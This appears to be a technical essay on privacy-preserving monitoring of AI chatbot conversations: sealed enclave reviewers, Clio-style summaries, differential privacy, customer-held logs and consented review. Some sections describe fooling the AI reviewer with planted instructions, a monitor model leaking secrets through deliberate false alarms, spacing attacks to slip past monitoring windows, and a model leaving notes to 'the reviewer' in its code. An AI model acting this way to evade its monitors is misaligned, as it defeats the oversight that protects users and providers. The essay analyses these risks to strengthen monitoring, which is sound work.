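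Such a review produces evidence about the chatbot's behaviour as well as its software. The value of the review depends on how well the reviewer judges and on how much the enclave may release. An output detailed enough to expose one bad answer often reveals something about the person who received that answer.

### A plan that both sides sign

A lab that monitors conversations for bioweapons research could use the same software to look for political opinions by changing only the description of what to flag, which customers can't see. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a protocol that lets customers confirm what the lab is looking for. *Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea in more detail.

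The lab and the customer first write and sign a plan. It sets out the kinds of questions the lab may ask, the prompts and programs that will answer them, the open model that will do the reading, and the form of the results. A bank's plan might allow questions about attacks on computer systems but none about employees' health.

The lab then encrypts each conversation with the enclave's public key and stores only the encrypted version. Only the enclave can decrypt it, so the lab can't read its own logs.

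To run a check, the lab sends the enclave the plan, the encrypted logs and a query. If the query falls outside the plan, the enclave rejects it without running it. Otherwise, the enclave decrypts the logs, runs the query and passes the answer through a filter that releases only what the plan allows. The lab can't widen the plan without a new signature from the customer.

The final filter can be ordinary code that limits what each run releases, for example to one bit (a single yes or no). That limit would hold even if someone tricked the model inside. But one bit can reveal something very private, such as whether an employee has asked about cancer treatment, and a lab that ran 1,000 queries could collect 1,000 bits. The customer's privacy therefore depends heavily on the check of each query and on how many queries the plan permits.

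A public demonstration runs the protocol in a real enclave. In its example, a user uploads a batch of her own chats, and the lab may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The demonstration is far from being a product, since anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and nobody with a real interest in breaking the system has tried to.

### Encrypted logs are still logs

*Auditor in a box* acknowledges that this is no longer zero data retention (ZDR), since the logs exist and poor security could expose them, and calls it "ZDR-lite". But keeping the text lets the lab compare requests across sessions and ask questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the conversations.

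The design ties the private key to one version of the program on one chip, which keeps the key away from the lab. But unless the enclave can transfer the key, a broken chip or a security fix to the program would leave the old logs unreadable.

The protocol also protects customers from a prying lab more than it helps anyone check the lab. The completeness problem remains, because the lab supplies the logs and could leave some conversations out. A reader commenting on *Auditor in a box* raised a similar objection, that data a party submits itself is too easy to tamper with, and suggested that it would be better to connect the enclave directly to the data centre.

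For audits of a lab, the post proposes relying more on people. An outside auditor would go into the company, look at its data and part of its code, and work out which questions are worth asking. The auditor would then set up automatic checks that release perhaps one bit a week, and return periodically to confirm that they are still connected to the real system. This seems more convincing than the sealed reviewer alone, because someone has looked for traffic that bypasses the reviewer, but it also requires a lab willing to let the auditor in.

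### Measured accuracy

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested a similar idea on private files. The owner wants to prove something about the files without showing them to anyone, for example that a program does what a published paper claims. An AI auditor in an enclave requests files from the owner's computer and reads them. An outside AI, the verifier, sends the auditor questions and gets one of four answers to each: true, false, unsure or error.

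A choice among four answers carries two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. Verifiably-scoped monitoring restricts the subject of the questions, whereas this design mainly restricts their number, although Rowstron notes that the owner could also approve each question in advance. Before the audit starts, the owner must commit to a hash of every file, which prevents anyone from swapping files partway through.

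Rowstron tried the system on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as private. The system answered five questions: whether the code matched the paper, whether the paper's results came from the code, whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Rowstron then repeated the audits with a wrong paper chosen at random, and compared the original answers with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool that had access to everything.

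| Test | Does the code match the paper? (42 answers) | Is the code any good? (63 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paper | 37 answers as expected; the other five looked right on inspection | No agreed right answers |
| Wrong paper | All 42 correctly "no" | 18 answers changed, although the code had not |
| Comparison with Gemini CLI | Agreed on all 42 | Disagreed on 11 |

Of the 63 answers that should have stayed the same, 18 (29%) changed. Rowstron describes these changes as less than 20% of the answers, but that figure counts all 105, including the 42 that were supposed to change when the paper did. In one case, the auditor called a program complete, while Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons.

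The reviewer did well on fairly factual questions but was unreliable on matters of judgement. Checking for a tenfold overdose is closer to a factual question, while deciding whether a chatbot gave good financial advice is closer to a matter of judgement. Rowstron also used Google's Gemini for the auditor, so it may share blind spots with Gemini CLI, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

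For the tests, Rowstron emulated an enclave on an ordinary computer, and the auditor sent what it read to a Gemini model outside the enclave. A smaller model that fits inside the enclave would keep the files private but would probably make more mistakes.

### Text written to mislead the reviewer

A reviewer has to read text that other people wrote, and that text may contain instructions such as "ignore any errors". Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep such instructions out without making the audit less thorough, so it relies on deterrence instead. Both sides sign a running hash of everything the auditor reads, so an owner who plants an instruction leaves lasting evidence. But only the owner can decrypt the detailed record, so someone would first have to suspect cheating and then persuade or compel the owner to hand it over.

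With verifiably-scoped monitoring, a cheat can practise on a private copy of the open model until a trick works. *Auditor in a box* suggests choosing at random among several models, so the same trick would have to fool all of them. Each side could also put its own secret detector in front of the reviewer.

A closed model would be harder to practise on, but the reader who commented on the post pointed out that it could pass on secrets through deliberate false alarms. It might falsely accuse a company whenever it used a certain training technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but whoever controlled the model would have learned that the company used the technique. The reader proposed a majority vote among five models from different countries, so that a deliberate false alarm would require three of them to collude.

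A reviewer can also be wrong when no one is trying to fool it. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic could see this because it had the transcripts. In a sealed system with no human access, its staff would have seen only a result reporting no problem.

### Appeals, and flags that nobody can read

*Auditor in a box* argues that when a reviewer raises a false alarm, there must be some fact that shows why it is false, and the accused party has every reason to produce it. Suppose the reviewer flags a customer for discussing a public figure, but the name actually refers to an internal product. The customer can submit a small correction to the data, or a second question whose answer would show the mistake. The enclave checks this evidence using prompts that both sides have signed.

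A public log records each appeal and its outcome, so if a dishonest customer keeps changing the text until the flag disappears, the failed appeals stay on record. The post concludes that an oversensitive reviewer is acceptable, since appeals will clear the innocent.

That may work for a few disputes between two companies, but it looks harder for a popular chatbot, where even a good classifier may raise about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations. The evidence may also not exist, because a toxicology student and a poisoner could type the same question, and the hospital or university that runs the service may not know which one did. Nobody appeals a failure that the reviewer missed, so appeals can't be used to estimate its detection rate. To estimate that rate, the operator could mix in artificial conversations with known faults and have the enclave report how many the reviewer caught.

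If only a count of flags left the enclave, nobody could act on them, so a plan can allow the enclave to send the flagged text to a named person. The review is then no longer fully sealed, but people read only a small share of the conversations.

### Summaries of many conversations

A provider may also want to know what is happening across its service without first choosing a list of problems to look for. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described as a way of finding "unknown unknowns".

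Clio first has a model summarise each conversation and leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

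Clio runs on conversations that Anthropic already holds, without a hardware-sealed environment, so users rely on the company's internal rules to keep staff from reading them. The 2024 study left out business and zero-retention customers, but it shows which failures remain when a company strips out the details of individual conversations.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and run studies with it for outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Its guidance to them, published in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), describes the tool's limits. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, however trivial. Group descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so a correct answer without caveats may be described as "overconfidence". Anthropic advises against using the groups to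 measure how common a harm is, and instead recommends questions with fixed answers, including one that means "nothing notable".

### What summaries can give away

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how easily such descriptions leak. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as fake email addresses, in about 60% of them. Software then grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their description.

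Two precautions reduced the leaks to zero: publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations, and deleting anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. This result slightly overstates the protection, because the deletion step was set up to recognise the planted strings. It would miss an identifying phrase such as "the only midwife in the village". But the 50 leaks came from a method that copied text directly, which Clio doesn't do.

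The precautions also reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 missing groups held about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably contained a similarly small share of the conversations. But a rare failure would be most likely to show up in small, unusual groups.

Tools that don't quote conversations can still leak private information. Using artificial patients and a local copy of Clio, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes cause a summary to reveal another user's illness. The attack succeeded much less often as the number of conversations grew, but it still worked on a few targets among 100,000. Having a model check the summaries did not reliably prevent the leaks.

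Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published data, and they could not. That audit doesn't settle the objection, because it didn't test whether someone could have planted conversations beforehand.

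Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which should help with privacy but will hide more failures. Each outside study sampled about 250,000 conversations. With a minimum of 25, a failure would appear only if it occurred in at least one conversation in 10,000 and the software put all 25 examples in the same group.

### Adding noise instead

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail Google's system, which relies on a mathematical guarantee. Google uses the system to learn what people do with Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. Only users who have switched on a setting to help improve the app take part.

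The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, itself in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list. One of them runs a small language model that assigns each transcript a topic, such as "business meeting" or "reminder". Another counts the transcripts on each topic, adds random noise to the counts and releases the noisy counts.

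Outsiders can inspect the source code and check that the enclaves run it. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through indirect clues such as timing. The system is meant to delete uploads after a set period, but outsiders can't verify that it does. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, from Google Research, describes a different design, which adds cryptography to the enclaves so that users don't have to rely on the hardware alone.

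The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the published results. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that Google's developers can therefore change the question freely. Even a question designed to single out one user would reveal almost nothing about that user. For the same reason, developers could learn almost nothing about whether the AI gave one terrible answer, even if they designed a question to find it.

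*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary category, "alien encounter", which is so rare that the system withholds it. Tandon reported that Google's production system still ran on ordinary processors, with a model of four billion weights and up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) introduced a newer Google method that extends the guarantee to written summaries like Clio's.

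### Why a single failure disappears

Take two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra, bad conversation. Differential privacy requires that, for any set of possible outputs S,

Pr(output in S, with the bad conversation) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output in S, without it)

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give a stronger privacy guarantee. Google's version also allows a tiny extra probability, which makes little difference here.

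Suppose a regulator raises an alarm if the published figure seems too high, and let S be the set of figures that would trigger it. The regulator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ε = 1, the value Google reports for Recorder, the chance of an alarm when there has been one bad conversation is at most e × 5%, or about 13.6%. The inequality holds for every possible S, so no other way of analysing the published figure can exceed that limit.

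A simple count reaches the limit exactly. To publish the number of bad conversations with ε = 1, the enclave can add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The regulator should raise the alarm when the published count exceeds 2.3. Noise alone exceeds that threshold 5% of the time, and noise plus one real failure exceeds it 13.6% of the time.

People who don't trust any enclave can have each device add its own noise before sending anything. With ε = 1, each device reports the truth 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. Among a million users with no failures, about 269,000 would still report one. An analyst can subtract the expected number of false reports, but chance variation leaves a typical error of about 960 events:

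√(1,000,000 × 0.73 × 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27) ≈ 960

The table gives the regulator's chance of noticing a problem among a million users, with false alarms held to 5%. It assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that each bad conversation involves a different user.

| Bad conversations | Noise added to the total in an enclave | Noise added on each device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% |
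| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 27% |
| 3,200 | Almost 100% | 95% |

With an enclave, the privacy noise of 1.4 can hide one failure but not five, which matters little for a service with a million users. In practice, the reviewer's own mistakes would matter more, because even a good classifier's false alarms vary by about 30 by chance, which is enough to hide five failures. Adding noise on each device is much more damaging, because it can hide thousands of failures.

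The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as covering each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions are equivalent only if a phone uploads once in the period. A user who uploads 30 times gets weaker protection, and a failure that affects the same user 30 times is easier to see.

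### Telling the customer is different

The 13.6% limit applies to figures the enclave publishes, not to an alert sent only to the customer whose conversation it was. If a hospital is already entitled to read its chatbot's conversations, the enclave can send it the exact text of a wrong answer without revealing it to anyone else, and the hospital can then call the patient. Anthropic's newer safeguards for businesses similarly send flags to the customer's own staff.

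This makes alerts much better than statistics for case A, the toddler's overdose, provided the reviewer checks doses. Regulators and the public would still get only the noisy count. They would have to trust the hospital to report what it had learned, and a hospital that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to.

The lab could also receive exact alerts if the customer agreed. Verifiably-scoped monitoring allows this because its yes-or-no answers need not contain noise. The customer then knowingly gives up some privacy in return for a warning that works, and the plan determines how much privacy is given up.

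### The bank's assistant and the unforeseen failure

Noisy totals work well for the biased bank assistant in case B. Suppose it serves 10,000 customers with foreign names and 10,000 others, and gives poor advice to 6% of the first group and 5% of the second. The difference is 100 customers, while chance variation between the groups is about 32. Noise added in an enclave would contribute only about two more, so the bias would probably show. If each device added the noise instead, the error would be about 136, which is larger than the difference.

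The reviewer would need to know, or guess, which names are foreign. An enclave is a fairly good place to label them, because nobody outside would see the labels. But someone has to think of comparing the groups, and a reviewer that can't recognise slightly worse advice will miss the bias in both.

An attacker who spreads a task over several sessions is much harder to catch this way. Google's system clears the model's memory after each upload, so the model never processes two sessions together. Clio can find coordinated misuse when many accounts do similar things, and it led Anthropic to ban a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. But one careful attacker with three accounts would fall below any reasonable minimum group size. Verifiably-scoped monitoring has a better chance of catching this attacker, because the enclave can analyze the stored sessions together if the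 plan permits it.

For case C, the failure nobody had thought to look for, Clio's open-ended grouping is an advantage over a fixed list of questions, but it still needs a starting question. A summary of what each user asked for would not mention that the model had been leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code. Asking whether the model did anything odd might reveal the notes, but it might also lead Claude to criticise a great many harmless conversations.

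Google's developers can run a new analysis on new uploads, but they may not be able to run it on old ones. The key service limits how many times each upload can contribute to a result, so that analysts can't average the noise away. In the example that Cheu and colleagues give, the limit is once. If developers use that one time to sort conversations by topic, nobody can later use the same conversations to look for a newly discovered fault.

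Verifiably-scoped monitoring keeps conversations in encrypted form, so a lab can later ask new questions about them. The lab would have to notice a problem before the logs were deleted, and the customer would have to sign a new plan. The customer might well refuse if the answers could embarrass its own staff.

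## Logs held by the customer or on the user's device

A provider can also avoid storing conversation records itself by leaving them with the customer or on the user's device. Anyone who wants to know how the AI behaved then has to ask whoever holds the records.

The log may sit on a personal device, in a company's own cloud account, or on the provider's servers, encrypted with the customer's key. These arrangements differ in who can destroy the evidence. A phone's owner can delete a chat, and a company's administrators can empty its cloud storage. When the provider stores the encrypted text, neither side should be able to read it alone, but the provider can still destroy it by deleting the file, as can the customer by deleting the key.

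### How a customer's key works

Customers usually keep their master key in a key service run by a cloud company. Software encrypts each conversation with a new key, uses the service to encrypt that key under the master key, and stores the encrypted conversation and encrypted key together. To read the conversation later, a monitoring program sends the encrypted key back to the service. The service checks that the program has permission, decrypts the conversation's key and logs the request. The master key never leaves the service. If the customer withdraws permission, the program can no longer read any conversations it has not already decrypted.

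The customer can use the service's notes as a rough check on the provider. If the monitor is expected to open 10,000 conversations a day and the notes list 15,000 requests, the customer can ask why. But a program with permission to open a conversation could also copy it, and the notes would look normal.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both came out of the 2026 dispute over retention. They let the provider's software look for patterns in text that the customer stores, and they still check each request as it arrives.

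According to Convective, OpenAI's system stores a conversation only if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, and the customer must not delete them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is. If the customer has switched on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record.

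Anthropic's system stores the conversations that its monitoring needs in the customer's cloud account and analyses a rolling window of them. When it detects a possible threat, it creates what the company calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that the customer's security team can collect these cases from its storage or feed them into its existing security alert software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself.

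| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer stores | Referred and sampled exchanges | Inputs and outputs |
| Where | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| For how long | 30 days | A rolling window of unstated length |
| What the software looks for | Misuse across related requests; agents exceeding their authority | Offensive cyber or biological work; stolen credentials; agents exceeding their users' intentions |
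| What the provider's staff see | The alert's category and severity | No conversation text |
| What the customer gets | The full alert | A Safety Case |
| Who investigates | The customer, which may share text to appeal | The customer |
| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services |

Anthropic's September design offered customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. If a business only moved the data to its own account, Anthropic employees could still read its flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data.

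OpenAI also has a version for text on its own servers, called Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"). It can impose this on a customer by making a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to this text and that its staff would have no copy. But OpenAI makes an exception for reviews required by law, which would mean little if it could not read the text, so a customer should ask exactly who can decrypt it. Private Retention also works with only a few of OpenAI's interfaces, and not with live voice.

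Both systems were in use by December 2026, but neither was open to everyone. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. OpenAI's customers still need approval for ZDR and have to set up their own storage. Anthropic's public beta covers its own platform (including the version on Amazon's cloud), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. In the autumn, Anthropic warned on the sign-up page for *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* that applying did not guarantee access.

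### Finding an attack spread over many sessions

These systems are most clearly useful when credentials are stolen, because each of the thief's requests can look like ordinary work. Anthropic's September threat report, which Pogorelec cites, described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

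The length of the window limits which activity the monitor can connect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that Anthropic has not disclosed how long its window is. If the window is 30 days, an attacker could split a job into five steps and space them 31 days apart so that no two appear in the same window, but the attack would take four months. With a seven-day window, a similarly spaced attack would take about a month.

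OpenAI's system has a different limit, because it stores only some exchanges. Suppose an attack consists of ten requests, and the first classifier independently refers each one with a 30% chance. The chance that at least two reach storage, where software can compare them, is about 85%. If the attacker disguises the requests so well that each has only a 2% chance of being referred, that chance falls to under 2%. The first classifier therefore has to refer exchanges on fairly weak evidence, which has little downside because they go to software rather than to a person.

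The sampled exchanges could also be used to estimate how often a chatbot fails. If a hospital's chatbot had a million exchanges in a month and the system kept a random 1%, the hospital's pharmacists could read those 10,000. If they found no wrong doses, the rule of three would put the rate of wrong doses below three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This would require a truly random sample and a way for the hospital to decrypt it. Neither is certain, because OpenAI designed the sampling for safety monitoring.

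Neither system is built to detect the biased bank assistant in case B. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials among the things its monitor looks for, and slightly worse advice to customers with foreign names doesn't fit any of these categories. But if the bank keeps the full text, its own analysts can compare the advice those customers got with the advice others got. The monitor probably wouldn't flag the toddler's overdose in case A either, but whoever runs the chatbot could look up the conversation if the parent complained before the text expired.

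An attacker could also spread the work over several companies' accounts, so that no single company would have records of the whole pattern. OpenAI would see if three customers received the same kind of alert in one week, because it gets the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic sends its flags directly to customers and has not explained in its announcement what it learns itself. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services, all the data stays with the cloud company, which may make such patterns harder for Anthropic to find.

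### What outsiders still can't check

When OpenAI previewed its system, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that the design was feasible and that verification would be the hard part (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He said the system detects misuse but doesn't give a business a forensic record, and that OpenAI had never claimed it did. In his view, ZDR makes the customer responsible for keeping evidence.

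Customers know the broad categories that the monitors look for, but not exactly what triggers an alert, because an attacker who knew the exact criteria could write requests that avoid them. This makes a month without alerts hard to interpret, since there may have been no misuse or the monitor may have missed it.

A customer could estimate the monitor's miss rate by staging attacks. Suppose a bank's security team runs 30 mock attacks, each spread over several sessions, and the monitor catches all of them. By the rule of three, the bank can conclude that the monitor misses fewer than about 10% of attacks like these. If eight banks got the same result and pooled their data, the 240 detected attacks would lower the bound to about 1.25%. The banks would need the provider's agreement, because mock attacks could get their accounts suspended, but a provider that knew about the tests could watch those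 accounts more closely. The result would also be weak evidence about attackers who work differently from the banks' own testers.

An update to the monitor could make such results out of date. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems of private monitoring. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure.

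The promise that staff can't read conversations is also hard to confirm, because the monitor has to decrypt them. Remote attestation could show which monitoring program decrypted them, and Tetali argues that attestation and similar tools can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. Neither company offered attestations in the announcement of its system. Without them, the customer has to rely on the provider's contract, the customer's own record of key requests, and whatever an auditor will certify.

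Protecting privacy also makes the monitor harder to improve. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the stored text to train its classifiers, so it can learn from an attack they missed only if the customer notices the attack and chooses to share the details.

### Logs on a phone or laptop

For private individuals, a local log matters mainly when the model runs on their own device or a service processes their messages without keeping them. With the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps, the provider has its own copy of the conversation.

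Text logs take little storage. Someone who has 100 exchanges a day, at four kilobytes each, produces about 150 megabytes a year, roughly as much as a few dozen photos. An agent that works by looking at a screen needs much more. If it saves a half-megabyte screenshot for each of 2,000 actions a day, it will fill a gigabyte daily, and the software will have to delete old records fairly soon.

Local logs are easily lost when the owner breaks a phone, reinstalls the app or sells a laptop. If one log in ten disappears each year by chance, investigators studying 1,000 harmed users would still have about 900 logs after a year, but a user whose log was lost may have no case. Deliberate deletion distorts the statistics more, because people are more likely to delete conversations about illness, sex or suicide than ones about recipes. The surviving logs would then make the AI look better than it was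 in the conversations where mistakes matter most.

Other people in the household may be able to read the log. A partner often knows the phone's passcode, and families share tablets. For a woman who has asked an AI how to leave a violent husband, a complete and permanent record may be more dangerous than a wrong answer. She needs to be able to delete it quickly and without a trace. An investigator would want a log that is hard to delete and that shows when something is missing, and no setting can satisfy both. A separate passcode for the AI app helps against casual snooping, but not against someone who can force her to reveal it.

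The owner can also change the log. Many programs that run models on a laptop save chats as ordinary files, which anyone can alter in a text editor. A receipt signed by the provider would show whether a hosted model's reply is genuine. A local model has no provider to sign its replies, so the device's security chip would have to sign each entry as the app writes it. Few ordinary users could arrange this after something had gone wrong.

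A local model does make one part of an investigation easier. The weights are on the device, so an expert can ask the same model the same question many times. If the model recommends ten times the safe dose in 40 of 100 attempts, the parent's story becomes much more believable, even without a signature. If it never does, the log may still be genuine, because a rare error might not recur in 100 attempts.

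An export needs more than the visible chat to be usable as evidence. Investigators would also want the exact model version, the time of each message, any hidden instructions from the app's developer, and any documents or web pages the model had read. A screenshot has almost none of this. Handing over the phone might supply the missing details, but it would also expose the owner's photos, messages and location history, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to report a bad answer.

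### When an agent does the work

When someone uses a personal agent, their device may hold only part of the record. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user has connected. Much of their activity therefore happens away from the user's phone. If such an agent emailed the wrong person, the phone might show only the request and a short report that the task was finished.

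Connected apps often have better records than the phone, such as the sent message or a shop's order. But these records usually won't show whether the agent misunderstood the user or followed an instruction hidden in a web page.

An agent that runs on the user's own laptop may have permission to change any of the user's files, including its own log. An agent asked to free up disk space could reasonably delete a large folder of old records without intending to hide anything. Developers can prevent this by sending each entry to storage that the agent can add to but not erase, and by running the logging program under a separate account.

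Amazon's cloud storage offers companies a similar protection, a lock that stops even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date. OpenAI's index also helps, because it still lists records that have vanished from the customer's storage. If the index also contained a fingerprint of each one, OpenAI could tell when someone had altered a record.

### Who wants the log found

A company whose access key has been stolen is a victim with a strong reason to investigate, so sending it the alert works well. It may be slower to tell others, because its own customers will ask how the thief got in.

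If an employee has misused the model, the company probably wants to know but may prefer to deal with it quietly. OpenAI would still receive the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. This makes it harder for the company to hide misuse from OpenAI, though not from the public. If the company itself is the attacker, an alert to its own security team is useless. The main protections are then the checks on each request and the approval process that decides who gets these arrangements.

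The worst incentives arise when a company's AI product harms somebody outside the company. Suppose a hospital finds in its log that its chatbot told a patient the wrong dose. Telling the patient would cost the hospital $100,000 in compensation, while getting caught hiding the error would cost $1 million. If the hospital cared only about money, it would stay silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 10%. The chance could easily be lower than that if the log expires after 30 days and the patient suspects nothing.

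Many doctors would tell the patient anyway, but the hospital can avoid the dilemma by never searching for wrong doses. The bank with the biased assistant can likewise avoid looking for discrimination, since a study that found it would give every affected customer grounds to complain. A full log lets a company find such failures, but sometimes also gives it a reason to avoid looking for them.

The patient may then be the only witness, and often a poor one. She can report an answer that was obviously dangerous, but she can't know whether customers with other names got better advice. She may have closed the chat window without saving the conversation. If she died after following the advice, her family may be unable to unlock her phone. For a chatbot that gives advice on health or money, it would help if users automatically received their own signed copy of the log, because the company and the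 user would tend to lose it for different reasons. Users who share a phone with someone they fear would need to be able to refuse the copy.

Providers also have mixed incentives. A provider wants to catch attackers who could embarrass it, but may be less eager to discover that its model gives bad medical advice. If only customers hold the conversation logs, the provider can truthfully say that it has no record of such cases.

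### The regulated firms' reply

Banks, law firms and drug companies told Anthropic that a person should still look at flags, to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but that this person had to be on their own staff. Confidentiality rules often bar a provider's reviewers from seeing the material, so these customers have a good answer to the objection that they can't be trusted to review themselves.

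Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The bank decides how to respond when the monitor flags something, but it doesn't choose what gets flagged, so it can't simply switch off alerts it doesn't like. Eight members of a banking-security group helped decide who would hold the data and keys and when a person could look at the data.

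These firms also have experience with this kind of work from long monitoring their own employees for theft and leaks. The workload will depend on the monitor's accuracy. At two minutes per alert and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, a bank with a million conversations a day would need four or five people reading full time. If the monitor flagged conversations as rarely as Anthropic's late check of its contractors' conversations did, one person could review a day's alerts in 20 minutes.

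Customers' praise for the two systems is weaker evidence than it may appear. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, Zach Powers, security chief of the healthcare company Abridge, praises OpenAI for listening to its customers, but his praise doesn't show how many attacks the system catches. The firms that advised Anthropic were large buyers that wanted access to its models, not the patients or account holders whose conversations are in the logs.

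The firms' argument is strongest for stolen keys and misuse by staff, where the company is usually the injured party. It doesn't resolve the hospital's dilemma, because a reviewer with full clearance still works for the hospital. Separating the reviewers from the team that runs the chatbot would help, especially if they reported to the board. A bank also has outside examiners who can ask for its alerts and what its staff did about each one, but they can read the underlying conversations only if the bank still has them.

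## Review of conversations users agree to share

Consented review means human or automated reading of conversations whose users agreed to share them. For example, a patient who got wrong dosage advice from a hospital's chatbot, and still has the conversation, can give it to a regulator, a researcher or the company that built the model instead of relying on the hospital's own reviewers. Consented review is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR) as long as the provider deletes everything else. ZDR customers are businesses, so the business usually has to agree too. A bank's employee, for instance, has no right to give away the bank's confidential text.

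A shared conversation is better evidence than a count or a signed hash because the reviewer can read all of it. But users choose what to share, and the conversations they don't share may be different.

### Four ways of asking

| Form | How a conversation gets chosen | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Standing opt-in | The user agrees once, and the agreement covers all later conversations | Following the same people over time |
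| Random request | Software picks a conversation at random and asks the user for it | Estimating failure rates, if enough people agree |
| Report button | The user sends a conversation when something seems wrong | Finding harms that users notice |
| Donated history | The user exports past conversations and gives them to researchers | Finding patterns across one person's conversations |

A report button is easy to add, and the parent in case A could use one after a pharmacist spotted the overdose. But people rarely use feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant. They rated about 200 of its roughly 36,000 replies (0.6%) with a thumbs up or down.

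Users also let many failures pass without comment. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations with older ChatGPT models. It found failures, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted, in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same prompts, but most of their failures were still invisible. Some silent users may have noticed the problem and left, but a report button would miss those cases too.

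Users sometimes welcome conversations that harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than average. If a chatbot has confirmed a user's delusion, that user has no reason to report the conversation. Asking randomly chosen users to share their conversations would work better than relying on reports only if that user agreed to share and the reviewer could recognise the harm from the text.

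People can also misread trends in rated conversations. Anthropic keeps these conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to look back over a year. Signs of potential harm increased, but they couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### What 20,000 clean conversations prove

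Suppose a service handles one million conversations in a month, and users agree to share 2% of them. Reviewers read all 20,000 and find no failures. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.015% for the kind of conversation people share. They can't conclude anything about the other 980,000 without assuming something about how those differ from the shared ones.

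Without any assumption about the unshared conversations, all of them could be failures, so the true failure rate for the month could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A rate of 98% is implausible, but ruling it out requires other evidence, such as tests of the model or a lack of complaints. Collecting shared conversations for ten months instead of one would lower the bound for sharers to 0.0015%, but the worst case would stay at 98%.

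A more useful calculation assumes that failures are k times as common among conversations that users refuse to share. If r is the share of conversations that users agree to hand over and p is the failure rate among those, the overall rate is

rp + (1 − r)kp

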